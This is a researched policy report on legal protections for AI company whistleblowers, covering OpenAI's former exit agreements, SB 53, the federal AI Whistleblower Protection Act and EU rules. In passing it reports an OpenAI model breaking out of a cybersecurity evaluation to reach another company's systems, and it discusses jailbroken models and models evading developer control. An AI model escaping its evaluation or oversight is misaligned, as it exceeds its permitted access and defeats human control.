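# Whistleblower protections for AI company insiders: the case for and against

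## How AI employees came to ask for protection

Whistleblower protections are laws that forbid employers from punishing someone for reporting wrongdoing or danger. In the United States, the protections for private companies' workers are spread across many laws, most of which cover one industry or one type of wrongdoing. Since 2024, people who work at frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) have argued that these laws don't cover the dangers they worry about most, and legislators have begun to write rules specifically for these workers.

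AI employees' calls for protection grew largely out of a choice Daniel Kokotajlo faced in 2024. Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, resigned because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, meaning software that could do anything a human can. When he left, OpenAI asked him to sign a promise never to criticise the company. He refused, although he risked losing his vested equity, the ownership stake he had already earned as part of his pay. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the stake at nearly $2 million. (All three writers favour stronger protections, and Koch runs an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers.)

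Kokotajlo's own account is more modest than the retellings. A user called simeon_c had started a forum thread suggesting that somebody compensate him. Kokotajlo wrote there that the equity was hard to value but would probably have been about 85% of his family's net worth. He was willing to give it up to keep his ability to criticise OpenAI later, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say.

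He also pointed out that he was still not completely free to speak, because he had signed a non-disclosure agreement when he joined. Such agreements, which forbid sharing a company's confidential information, are ordinary. Another participant in the thread had signed OpenAI's about three times, once just to attend an event, and saw nothing wrong with it. Someone bound only by a non-disclosure agreement may call a former employer reckless but may not share the confidential evidence. A non-disparagement agreement forbids the criticism itself, even when every fact in it is already public.

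### How the exit papers worked

The public learned of the arrangement on 17 May 2024, when Vox published Kelsey Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024), which described exit terms that barred former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed breached it, which helps explain why so few people had heard of it. Five days later Vox published a second article by Piper, drawing on hundreds of pages of leaked documents that show in some detail how the arrangement worked.

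The events that led AI employees to ask for protection began well before anyone resigned. On 10 April 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the incorporation documents of the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity. Under those documents, departing employees would lose their vested equity unless they signed a general release, a waiver of legal claims, within 60 days.

Departing OpenAI employees received long, complex termination papers that contained the gag terms. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the offer expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to review the papers, and a company representative restated the seven-day deadline. Another asked for two more weeks and was warned that not signing "could impact your equity". A contract normally requires each side to give the other something of value, called "consideration", but in return for lifelong silence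 OpenAI gave employees equity they had already earned.

Most people signed. After one person declined and found a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him instead that he would be excluded from future tender offers, the occasional share sales that the company organises. Because OpenAI is a private company, its staff cannot sell their holdings on a stock exchange and have to wait for these sales. Equity that its owner can never sell is worth little, but OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had never taken back anybody's equity. Other clauses gave the company sole discretion over who took part in tender offers and let it cut the holdings of anyone it dismissed to zero.

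Altman apologised on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity, that the provision should never have been in any document, and that he had not known about it. However, his signature is on the incorporation papers. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier, but he had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the equity condition. The signatures cast doubt on both accounts, though they do not prove that either man read every clause. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor, alleged in a declaration for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about the extent of his knowledge and involvement (Fortune, 2025).

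By 22 May OpenAI had said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers, release former employees from the ones they had signed (unless the promise ran both ways), and notify them. It also said it had never taken vested equity and never would, even from people who had not signed. If that holds for everybody, Kokotajlo kept his. OpenAI was vaguer about tender offers. A spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. This was only a forecast, while OpenAI's discretion was written into its contracts.

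The documents are strong evidence that a leading AI company made criticism very costly for the people best placed to offer it, though they are not evidence that any particular person was withholding a warning.

### A Right to Warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies turned the grievance into a set of demands in a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote as insiders, which here means current or former employees, contractors, advisers or outside testers who have non-public knowledge of an AI company's systems or conduct. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known scientists in the field, endorsed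 the letter.

The argument is roughly as follows. AI companies know things that outsiders do not about what their systems can do, how good the safeguards are, and how likely various harms are. They have only weak duties to tell governments any of this, no duty to tell anyone else, and financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments oversee them effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company, which may be the one failing to act. Ordinary whistleblower law does not help, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks employees fear are not yet regulated.

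That last step matters most. Suppose an engineer thinks her company has rushed the testing of a dangerous model. If no law requires the testing, she has no violation to report. Sayidali and colleagues describe a case from 2026, in which an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argue that if an employee had seen this coming and warned a government body, it is unclear whether the law would have protected the employee.

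Whistleblowing is an insider's reporting of wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. The report is internal if it goes to a manager, a compliance office or the board, and external if it goes to a regulator, the police or another outside body with power or expertise. A report to the public, usually through the press, is the widest kind of external report, and laws tend to protect it much less than a report to an agency. Retaliation is punishment for reporting, such as dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or loss of equity.

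First, the signatories asked companies not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to retaliate by interfering with vested pay. Second, they asked for a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Third, they asked for a culture of open criticism, in which staff could also speak to the public so long as they protected trade secrets.

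The fourth request is the contentious one. Hilton and colleagues wanted companies not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. They accepted that nobody should release confidential material unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous channel exists, concerns should go there first. Until a company builds one, however, they thought its employees should stay free to go to the public, presumably to give companies a reason to build it. The wording leaves open who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed.

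The signatories addressed all four requests to companies. They did not ask for a statute, though advocates of new statutes have repeated their complaint about existing law ever since. They also did not describe a specific danger at a specific company. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quoted Kokotajlo telling the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build artificial general intelligence first, but that is a judgement about the company's conduct that outsiders could not check. Defenders of the letter can fairly reply that people bound to confidentiality would not have included the evidence.

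### The complaint to the SEC

The next step was a formal letter to the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets and has no role in AI safety. According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, lawyers wrote the letter on 1 July 2024 for "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers who had recently filed a complaint about OpenAI. The press obtained the letter that month.

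The whistleblowers complained to the SEC because its Rule 21F-17(a) prohibits anyone from impeding a person who wants to communicate with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. The complaint therefore had to show only that OpenAI's contracts impeded such communication, not that any AI system was dangerous. *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (Luskin, 2024) summarises the alleged violations, but Luskin worked for the law firm that represented the whistleblowers, so hers is one side's account. The lawyers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. They also alleged that staff had to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, keep the agreements themselves secret, and waive the rewards that Congress had created to encourage reporting.

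By then, OpenAI had already promised to drop the non-disparagement clauses. The lawyers still asked the SEC to make companies tell current and past employees that the improper terms were void, and to fine companies even if they had since fixed their contracts.

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who had campaigned against such agreements for over a decade, wrote to Altman on 1 August (Grassley, 2024). He asked whether OpenAI had changed its agreements and requested copies. He also asked how many employees had sought to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, whether OpenAI had let them, and what SEC investigations the company had faced. He set a deadline of 15 August.

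The public does not know what the SEC did with the complaint, but the agency still enforces the rule. On 22 May 2026 it settled a case against the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from whistleblowing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). Even a victory over OpenAI would have protected only reports to the SEC, which regulates securities. An engineer who fears that a model could help someone make a pathogen might have a case that investors were misled, but she might well have nothing the SEC has the authority to investigate.

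### A report, a leak and a resignation

Three acts with quite different legal consequences took place at OpenAI within about two months. People blur the differences between them when they call nearly everyone in this story a whistleblower.

The complaint to the SEC was an attempt at a protected disclosure, a report that it is illegal to punish someone for making. The protection depends on what the report says, who makes it and who receives it, and someone who gets any of these wrong may have no protection. Whoever passed the exit papers to Vox leaked them, meaning that they gave confidential material to someone whom neither the company nor the law had approved to receive it. "Leak" here describes the legal position and implies no moral judgment. The leak probably did more than anything else to get the contracts changed, which happened within days, while the formal complaint has produced no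 visible result.

A public resignation may disclose nothing confidential. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems smarter than people, first announced only that he had resigned. Some days later he said he was worried that the company had moved away from a safety-focused culture. A former employee needs no whistleblower statute to voice such an opinion unless a contract forbids it. Similarly, Kokotajlo kept his freedom to criticise by refusing to sign, but his refusal was not a report to an authority.

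The confusion had practical consequences in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three researchers. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reported that the company had fired Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Congressman Greg Casar wrote that it looked like the firing of whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, explained that California law protects people who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside their own company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. He added that it probably shouldn't protect the latter, and he declined to judge the firings until he knew what the three had shared and with whom, which was not public when he wrote. By the end of October, twenty House Democrats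 had asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

Judging the three researchers admirable or careless does not settle what the law should be. Legislators had taken up that question well before the firings. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been before Congress since May 2025, and California's AI safety statute, SB 53, signed in September 2025, contains whistleblower provisions. Both sides largely agree that honest whistleblowers deserve respect, but they disagree about whether AI needs its own whistleblower rules or whether general employment, securities and safety law, with some amendments, could provide the same protection.

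## What the law protects now and what dedicated laws would add

General employment and securities law already protects some AI insiders, but an example shows its limits. A tester working in California for a frontier developer finds that a new model gives very effective help with making a biological weapon once a user has jailbroken it, or got round its refusals with carefully worded prompts. The company releases the model anyway, which no law forbids. She warns a government body, and the company dismisses her. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* uses a very similar case to explain the main gap in California's general law.

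### How general law treats the tester

The federal whistleblower laws for particular industries do not cover the tester. One protects railway workers who report hazardous conditions, for instance, and another protects people in food processing or transport who report breaches of food-safety law. The Occupational Safety and Health Act covers employers generally, but it deals with workplace safety, and a released model mostly endangers people outside the workplace.

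California's law matters most because most frontier developers are based there. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code forbids employers to punish an employee who reports a violation of any federal, state or local law. The report can go to a government agency or to somebody inside the company who has authority over the employee or the power to investigate. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the employer has broken the law, so the section also protects employees who are reasonably mistaken. It does not protect the tester, because she does not think her employer has broken any law. Her lawyer would probably look for a violation anyway, perhaps a public statement about the model's safety that misled customers, but finding one would help only if she had reported the misleading statement as well as the danger.

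Federal securities law fits her case even less well. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report breaches of securities law, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that its protection against retaliation covers only those who have reported to the SEC. If the tester had warned only a health agency, Dodd-Frank would not protect her, even if the company had also misled its investors.

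The history of Sarbanes-Oxley also shows that whistleblower protection can depend heavily on who counts as an employee. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) recount in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases were dismissed because the Labor Department read the law narrowly, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court later extended it to employees of a public company's contractors. AI companies rely on contractors and outside evaluators for much of their testing, so the same dispute could easily recur.

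Courts in many states also let employees sue if their firing violated a clearly established public policy. Firing someone for reporting a grave danger might qualify. But whistleblowers need to know whether they are protected before they risk their jobs, and LawAI points out that they often cannot predict whether a court will agree, even with a lawyer's help.

The tester would be much better protected in New York. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law covers former employees and independent contractors as well as current staff, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. She would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer first. Illinois also protects employees in any industry who report such dangers, and its statute requires only a good-faith belief.

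So a general whistleblower law can cover dangers that are legal. California could close much of the gap for the tester by adding New York's danger clause to section 1102.5, without mentioning AI. This supports the case for amending general law, although insiders in other states would still depend on their own legislatures.

### When a worry becomes a reportable danger

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal civil servants, and courts have been interpreting it for three decades. A leading case concerned Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, who had told the Washington Post that a shortage of officers was putting the public at risk. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court said judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would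 be. A vague or remote danger fails this test, but a well-described one can pass even if nobody has broken a rule.

The tester has strong evidence that the danger is serious, because she can show what the model wrote. But she cannot easily say how likely it is that somebody will follow the instructions, or when, and an employer's lawyer would call the danger speculative. A colleague who believed only that the company was moving too fast towards superhuman AI would almost certainly fail the test. That would exclude some of the worries in the *Right to Warn* letter, whose signatories were concerned about long-run risks as well as immediate ones.

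To have a reasonable belief, the insider must actually believe what she reports, and a reasonable person with the same knowledge and training must be able to believe it too. She does not have to be right. If biologists later established that the model's instructions would fail in a laboratory, the tester would keep her protection as long as her reading of the results was sensible. "Good faith" is easier to satisfy because it requires honesty but not good judgment. California's wording, "reasonable cause to believe", works in much the same way as reasonable belief.

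### SB 53: protection for some employees and some dangers

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large frontier developers" and have extra duties. In late January 2026, the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The list has probably grown as companies use more computation to train newer models.

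Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, added by SB 53, finally gives the tester some protection. According to the text on FindLaw, a frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk". This applies even if the developer has not broken any law.

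A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control over a model that results in death or injury, and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to injury or loss. A tester who looks for weapons-related abilities very likely qualifies, but it is unclear who else does. LawAI explains that a broad reading would cover anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might cover only the part of the safety team that handles catastrophic risks. An engineer on another team who came across the tester's results might have no protection for reporting them.

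The section does not cover contractors, although one who works full-time for a single company over a long period could try to persuade a court that she is really an employee. Earlier drafts had included contractors. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* found that the final text leaves out many job roles and that the bill's sponsor could not recall key details of the last-minute changes.

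The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the protection further. It means a foreseeable and material risk that, in a single incident, a model will play a significant part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also cause the harm in one of these ways:

- by giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
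- by carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The tester's case fits the weapons clause if she can reasonably believe that one attack could hurt more than 50 people. LawAI worries that this threshold will discourage people, because risks from AI are new and nobody can calculate them with much confidence. Taken literally, the threshold excludes a danger to 49 people, whereas New York's statute covers serious harm to one. The harm must also come from a single incident, so a model that contributed to hundreds of deaths at different times and places might never meet the requirement.

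The clause on cyberattacks leaves the largest gap. If a hacker directs a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the attack falls outside the definition no matter how many people it hurts, because a human is in charge. Criminal groups or foreign governments would direct many of the AI-enabled attacks that people fear. A model that gave excellent help with conventional explosives would also fall outside the definition, since the weapons clause does not mention them.

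The tester's protection also depends on whom she told. Section 1107.1 protects reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, even though companies must report their own critical safety incidents there. If the tester reported a danger that broke no law to that office instead of the attorney general, she could lose her protection. The section does not define "federal authority", which may not include members of Congress. It does not list the press either, so Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* overstates the protection when it describes the section as protecting employees who "warn the public".

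### How SB 53 creates violations to report

The duties SB 53 places on companies may help insiders more than its danger clause does. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about those risks. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

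Breaching any of these duties violates California law, so any employee can report a breach under the older section 1102.5, whether or not she is a covered employee or 50 lives are at stake. Suppose the tester's company had promised in its framework not to release any model that gave this kind of help with biological weapons. Releasing the model would then have broken the framework, and she could report the violation to any government agency, including the Office of Emergency Services.

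This protection depends on how much a company promises in its framework. If it promises little, employees have less to report, although the company still has to avoid misleading the public about the risks.

Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation, and share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom the report accuses. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a breach, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI points out that someone who reports an honest but poorly grounded worry has used the channel properly, yet has no claim under the section if the company identifies and punishes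 her. SB 53 does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to find out who made an anonymous report.

If the company retaliates, the employee can sue, and a court can award her legal fees if she wins. She can also ask for a temporary injunction, which could keep her in her job while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence, and an appeal does not suspend the injunction. The Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower rules, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A $10,000 fine is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million, so any real deterrent has to come from lawsuits and bad publicity.

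### The federal bill

Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (AIWPA) with Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, and other members of both parties. The bill is broader than SB 53 in most respects. Its text explicitly covers both employees and independent contractors, current and former, although descriptions of the bill differ on whether it covers contractors.

The proposed federal AI whistleblower law defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays a covered individual for work. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the people it protects as workers at AI companies, but the definition is not limited to those companies. A nurse or a power-grid engineer who reported that her employer was using AI dangerously could qualify too. This could matter a good deal in critical sectors, where the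 people who see a system fail may have no connection to its developer.

Staff of outside evaluation organisations have weaker protection. A frontier developer often gives such an organisation access to a model before release, without paying the individual researchers. The researcher is then an employee of the evaluator but has no working relationship with the developer. Gitau and colleagues conclude that the bill would not protect her against the developer. It would apparently stop her own employer from dismissing her, because she may report violations by any company, but the developer could still cut off her access or stop working with her organisation. They propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. (The four authors want Congress to pass the bill in a stronger form, and three of them also wrote the article by Sayidali and colleagues.)

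The bill protects reports about two kinds of problem. One is an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse in security that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means. The term covers a poorly guarded server that holds a model's weights, but not a flaw that lets users jailbreak the model. An insider who reports such a lapse does not have to show that anyone is in danger.

An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" when AI may pose a substantial and specific danger to national security or to the public's health or safety. The tester would rely on the second part. Unlike SB 53, that part sets no minimum number of deaths and does not limit how the harm comes about, so it would also cover a model that helps human hackers or bomb-makers.

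The words about responding appropriately are the most disputed part of the bill. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete them. They object that no other federal whistleblower statute has such a requirement, that nobody knows what an appropriate response is, and that any employer could cite a token measure as proof that it had responded. They also argue that the whistleblower would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate.

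That last objection goes a little too far. The bill protects someone who reports conduct that she "reasonably believes" is an AI violation, so the tester would need sensible grounds for thinking the response inadequate, not proof. She probably has them, because the company knew about her results and released the model unchanged. The wording would do more damage to early warnings. If she had gone to a regulator on the day she found the problem, the company would not yet have failed to respond. The same definition applies to internal reports, so even her first conversation with her manager might not be protected. Legislators may have wanted to spare companies that find a danger and deal with it promptly, but a law meant to prevent harm should protect insiders before their employer has failed to act.

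The bill is also limited to breaches of federal law. Someone who reported to a state agency that her company had broken SB 53 would have to rely on California law. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to people who report breaches of state AI laws, people who help a colleague report, and people who refuse an order they reasonably believe to be unlawful. They would also protect workers on visas, who may lose the right to live in the United States when they lose their jobs.

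The bill would protect disclosures to regulators, law enforcement, the US attorney general, any member or committee of Congress, and people inside the company with authority to act. It does not list private organisations or the press, so it would not have covered the disclosure that OpenAI accuses the three researchers it dismissed of making.

Gitau and colleagues would protect disclosure directly to the public when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when danger is imminent and serious. They call such protection unprecedented in American law, but federal civil servants already have some, as Chambers's interview with the Washington Post shows. Such protection would be a much larger change for private-sector workers.

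### From complaint to court

Under the AIWPA, a dismissed insider would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could take the case to a federal district court and ask for a jury.

The bill gives workers six years from the retaliation to go to court, or three years from when they learned the important facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. These generous limits could mislead people, because a worker must first complain to the Labor Department. For that complaint, the bill borrows the procedure of a statute protecting aviation workers, which allows only 90 days from the retaliation. Unless Congress clarifies this, an insider who spent four months looking for a lawyer might already have lost her chance to sue.

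A whistleblower who won under the bill would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The bill does not mention equity, which is part of pay at AI companies. It also imposes no fine on the company. Gitau and colleagues would add a fine of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation.

They also want injunctions like those in SB 53, so that people do not have to wait years for relief. The borrowed aviation procedure already offers some early relief by letting the Labor Department order reinstatement once investigators find reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated, even if the employer objects. But the whistleblower is still without a job while the department investigates.

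Under the bill, an employer could not enforce an agreement that waived these rights or that sent the dispute to arbitration before the worker could seek relief. Exit agreements like OpenAI's therefore could not have legally stopped anyone from making a protected report, though people might still have believed that they did. The bill does not forbid companies to put such intimidating language in a contract, whereas the SEC's Rule 21F-17 does forbid it for reports to that agency.

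### How an insider proves retaliation

Employers rarely admit they dismissed someone for reporting, so the rules about proof may decide more cases than the definitions. Suppose the tester's company dismisses her three weeks after her report and tells the court she had been missing deadlines.

Under both SB 53 and the AIWPA, she would have to prove, by the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not", that her report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. It need not be the main reason. Her evidence might be the timing, an angry message from a manager, or the fact that colleagues who missed as many deadlines kept their jobs. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), a Sarbanes-Oxley case, the Supreme Court held that a whistleblower does not also have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same aviation rule that the AIWPA would borrow, so the decision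 would probably apply to AI cases too.

The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have dismissed her even if she had never reported anything. A file of warnings about her deadlines might be enough if it predates the report, but probably not if the company started it the week after.

Sayidali and colleagues describe a case from January 2026 in which OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. These rules would help her only if her objections counted as protected disclosures. She would then have to show that they had contributed to the dismissal, and if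 she did, OpenAI would have to prove its explanation to the higher standard.

Gitau and colleagues would go further and have courts presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer can show otherwise. They take the idea from a California law, SB 497. The presumption would help people whose employers leave no written evidence, but would also make it riskier for a company to dismiss a poor performer who had recently made a report.

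### The European approach

A tester in Paris would be in a stronger position, mainly because her employer would have more legal duties. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. Releasing a model that helps people make pathogens, without adequate safeguards, could well breach those duties. Article 87 of the Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive, Directive 2019/1937, to reports of such breaches. The directive also covers reports of conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly violating it.

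The directive covers workers, self-employed people, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants, and people who work for contractors and suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation because of their connection to the whistleblower. LawAI criticises SB 53 for leaving out family members, since spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. An insider in the EU can report internally or go straight to a public authority. In limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public or a failure by the authorities to act, she can also go to the press.

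The European rule on proof favours the insider more than either American text. Once she has shown that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, she doesn't need separate evidence that the report contributed to the harm. The court presumes that the report was the cause, and the employer has to prove that it had good reasons for what it did.

The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, opened a confidential reporting tool in November 2025. The EU Whistleblower Directive did not cover reports of AI Act breaches until 2 August 2026, so for some months insiders could use the tool but lacked full legal protection. The directive works through national laws, and penalties and compensation differ by country.

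### The regimes compared

| Law | Who | What they may report | To whom | Main remedies | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | Violations of federal, state or local law | Government agencies; people in the company with authority | Lawsuit; fine of up to $10,000 | In force |
| Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank | Employees of public companies and their contractors; people who report to the SEC | Shareholder fraud; breaches of securities law | Federal agencies, Congress and supervisors; only the SEC for Dodd-Frank protection | Reinstatement and back pay, doubled under Dodd-Frank | In force |
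| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees and contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers | Supervisors and public bodies | Reinstatement, lost pay and other damages | In force |
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Dangers from catastrophic risks; breaches of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, people in the company with authority | Lawsuit, legal fees, temporary injunction | In force since 1 January 2026 |
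| AIWPA | Employees and contractors, current and former | AI security vulnerabilities; breaches of federal law; failure to respond to a danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, people in the company with authority | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | Pending |
| EU AI Act and Directive 2019/1937 | Workers, contractors, suppliers' staff and others | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, public authorities, sometimes the public | Set by national law | In force for AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026 |

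### What Congress might change

The AIWPA was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500, after Grassley tried in September to pass it without a recorded vote. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

Grassley and Coons had also proposed AI whistleblower protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The House approved its version of that bill on 22 July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a programme in it for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, but the programme concerns the Defense Department's own systems, and a reporting channel does not in itself protect the people who use it. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported that the leaders of both chambers had agreed to add restrictions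 on chip sales to China. In early December they had still not released the final text, so it is not yet clear whether the bill will include the whistleblower amendment.

A larger federal proposal could remove some protections for insiders in California. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican who also supports the AIWPA, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would override some state AI laws for three years. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) explains that the draft would displace state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft would leave general laws in place.

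California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 would therefore probably survive, as general employment laws. SB 53's duties on developers probably would not, leaving employees no breaches of SB 53 to report. Its protection for warnings about catastrophic risk might also be lost, since it applies only to frontier developers. The draft would replace SB 53's duties with federal ones, requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits twice a year and report critical incidents. Section 1102.5 covers violations of federal law, so it would still protect employees in California who reported a breach of these duties. The tester could again be unprotected, because her employer had not breached any.

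State laws are also widening what general whistleblower protections cover. New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers, takes effect in January 2027, and section 740 will protect workers in New York who report breaches of it. Federal override would remove those duties too. But by the end of November, Trahan was reworking a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, to displace only state laws weaker than its own, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

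## The case for dedicated protections

People who disagree about how far to regulate AI often agree on dedicated protections, meaning whistleblower rules written for the industry. The AIWPA's Senate sponsors include the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and the Democrats Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Obernolte, who introduced the House version with the Democrat Ted Lieu, has also led efforts to stop states from passing their own AI laws. Senator Chris Coons' press release, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), lists endorsements from whistleblower support groups, such as the National Whistleblower Center, and AI campaign groups, such as Encode AI.

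Part of the case for dedicated protections is fairness. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) start from the principle that employers should not punish people for disclosing corporate wrongdoing. Someone can accept this without believing that whistleblowers will prevent any disasters. Advocates also claim that the new rules would reduce harm to the public. That claim needs more support, and they offer several arguments for it.

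### What insiders know

A developer tests a new model before anyone outside the company uses it, so its staff are usually the first to see a dangerous result. They may also know which tests the company skipped and whether the safeguards it advertises work. Bullock and Arnold of LawAI argue that the people who helped create a model are often the only ones with enough information and expertise to identify its risks. When Coons introduced the bill, he said he had long worried that technology companies know far more about the harms of their products than regulators or independent researchers do.

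Companies in every industry know things their regulators don't. In *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) argue that this gap is especially wide in AI because the technology changes quickly, its inner workings are hard to understand, few government staff have the technical skills to assess it, and federal officials and the technology industry distrust each other. They infer that AI companies are more likely to act irresponsibly because outsiders cannot easily check on them. They also expect insiders to make oversight cheaper, since an agency that receives a good tip does not have to search for the problem itself.

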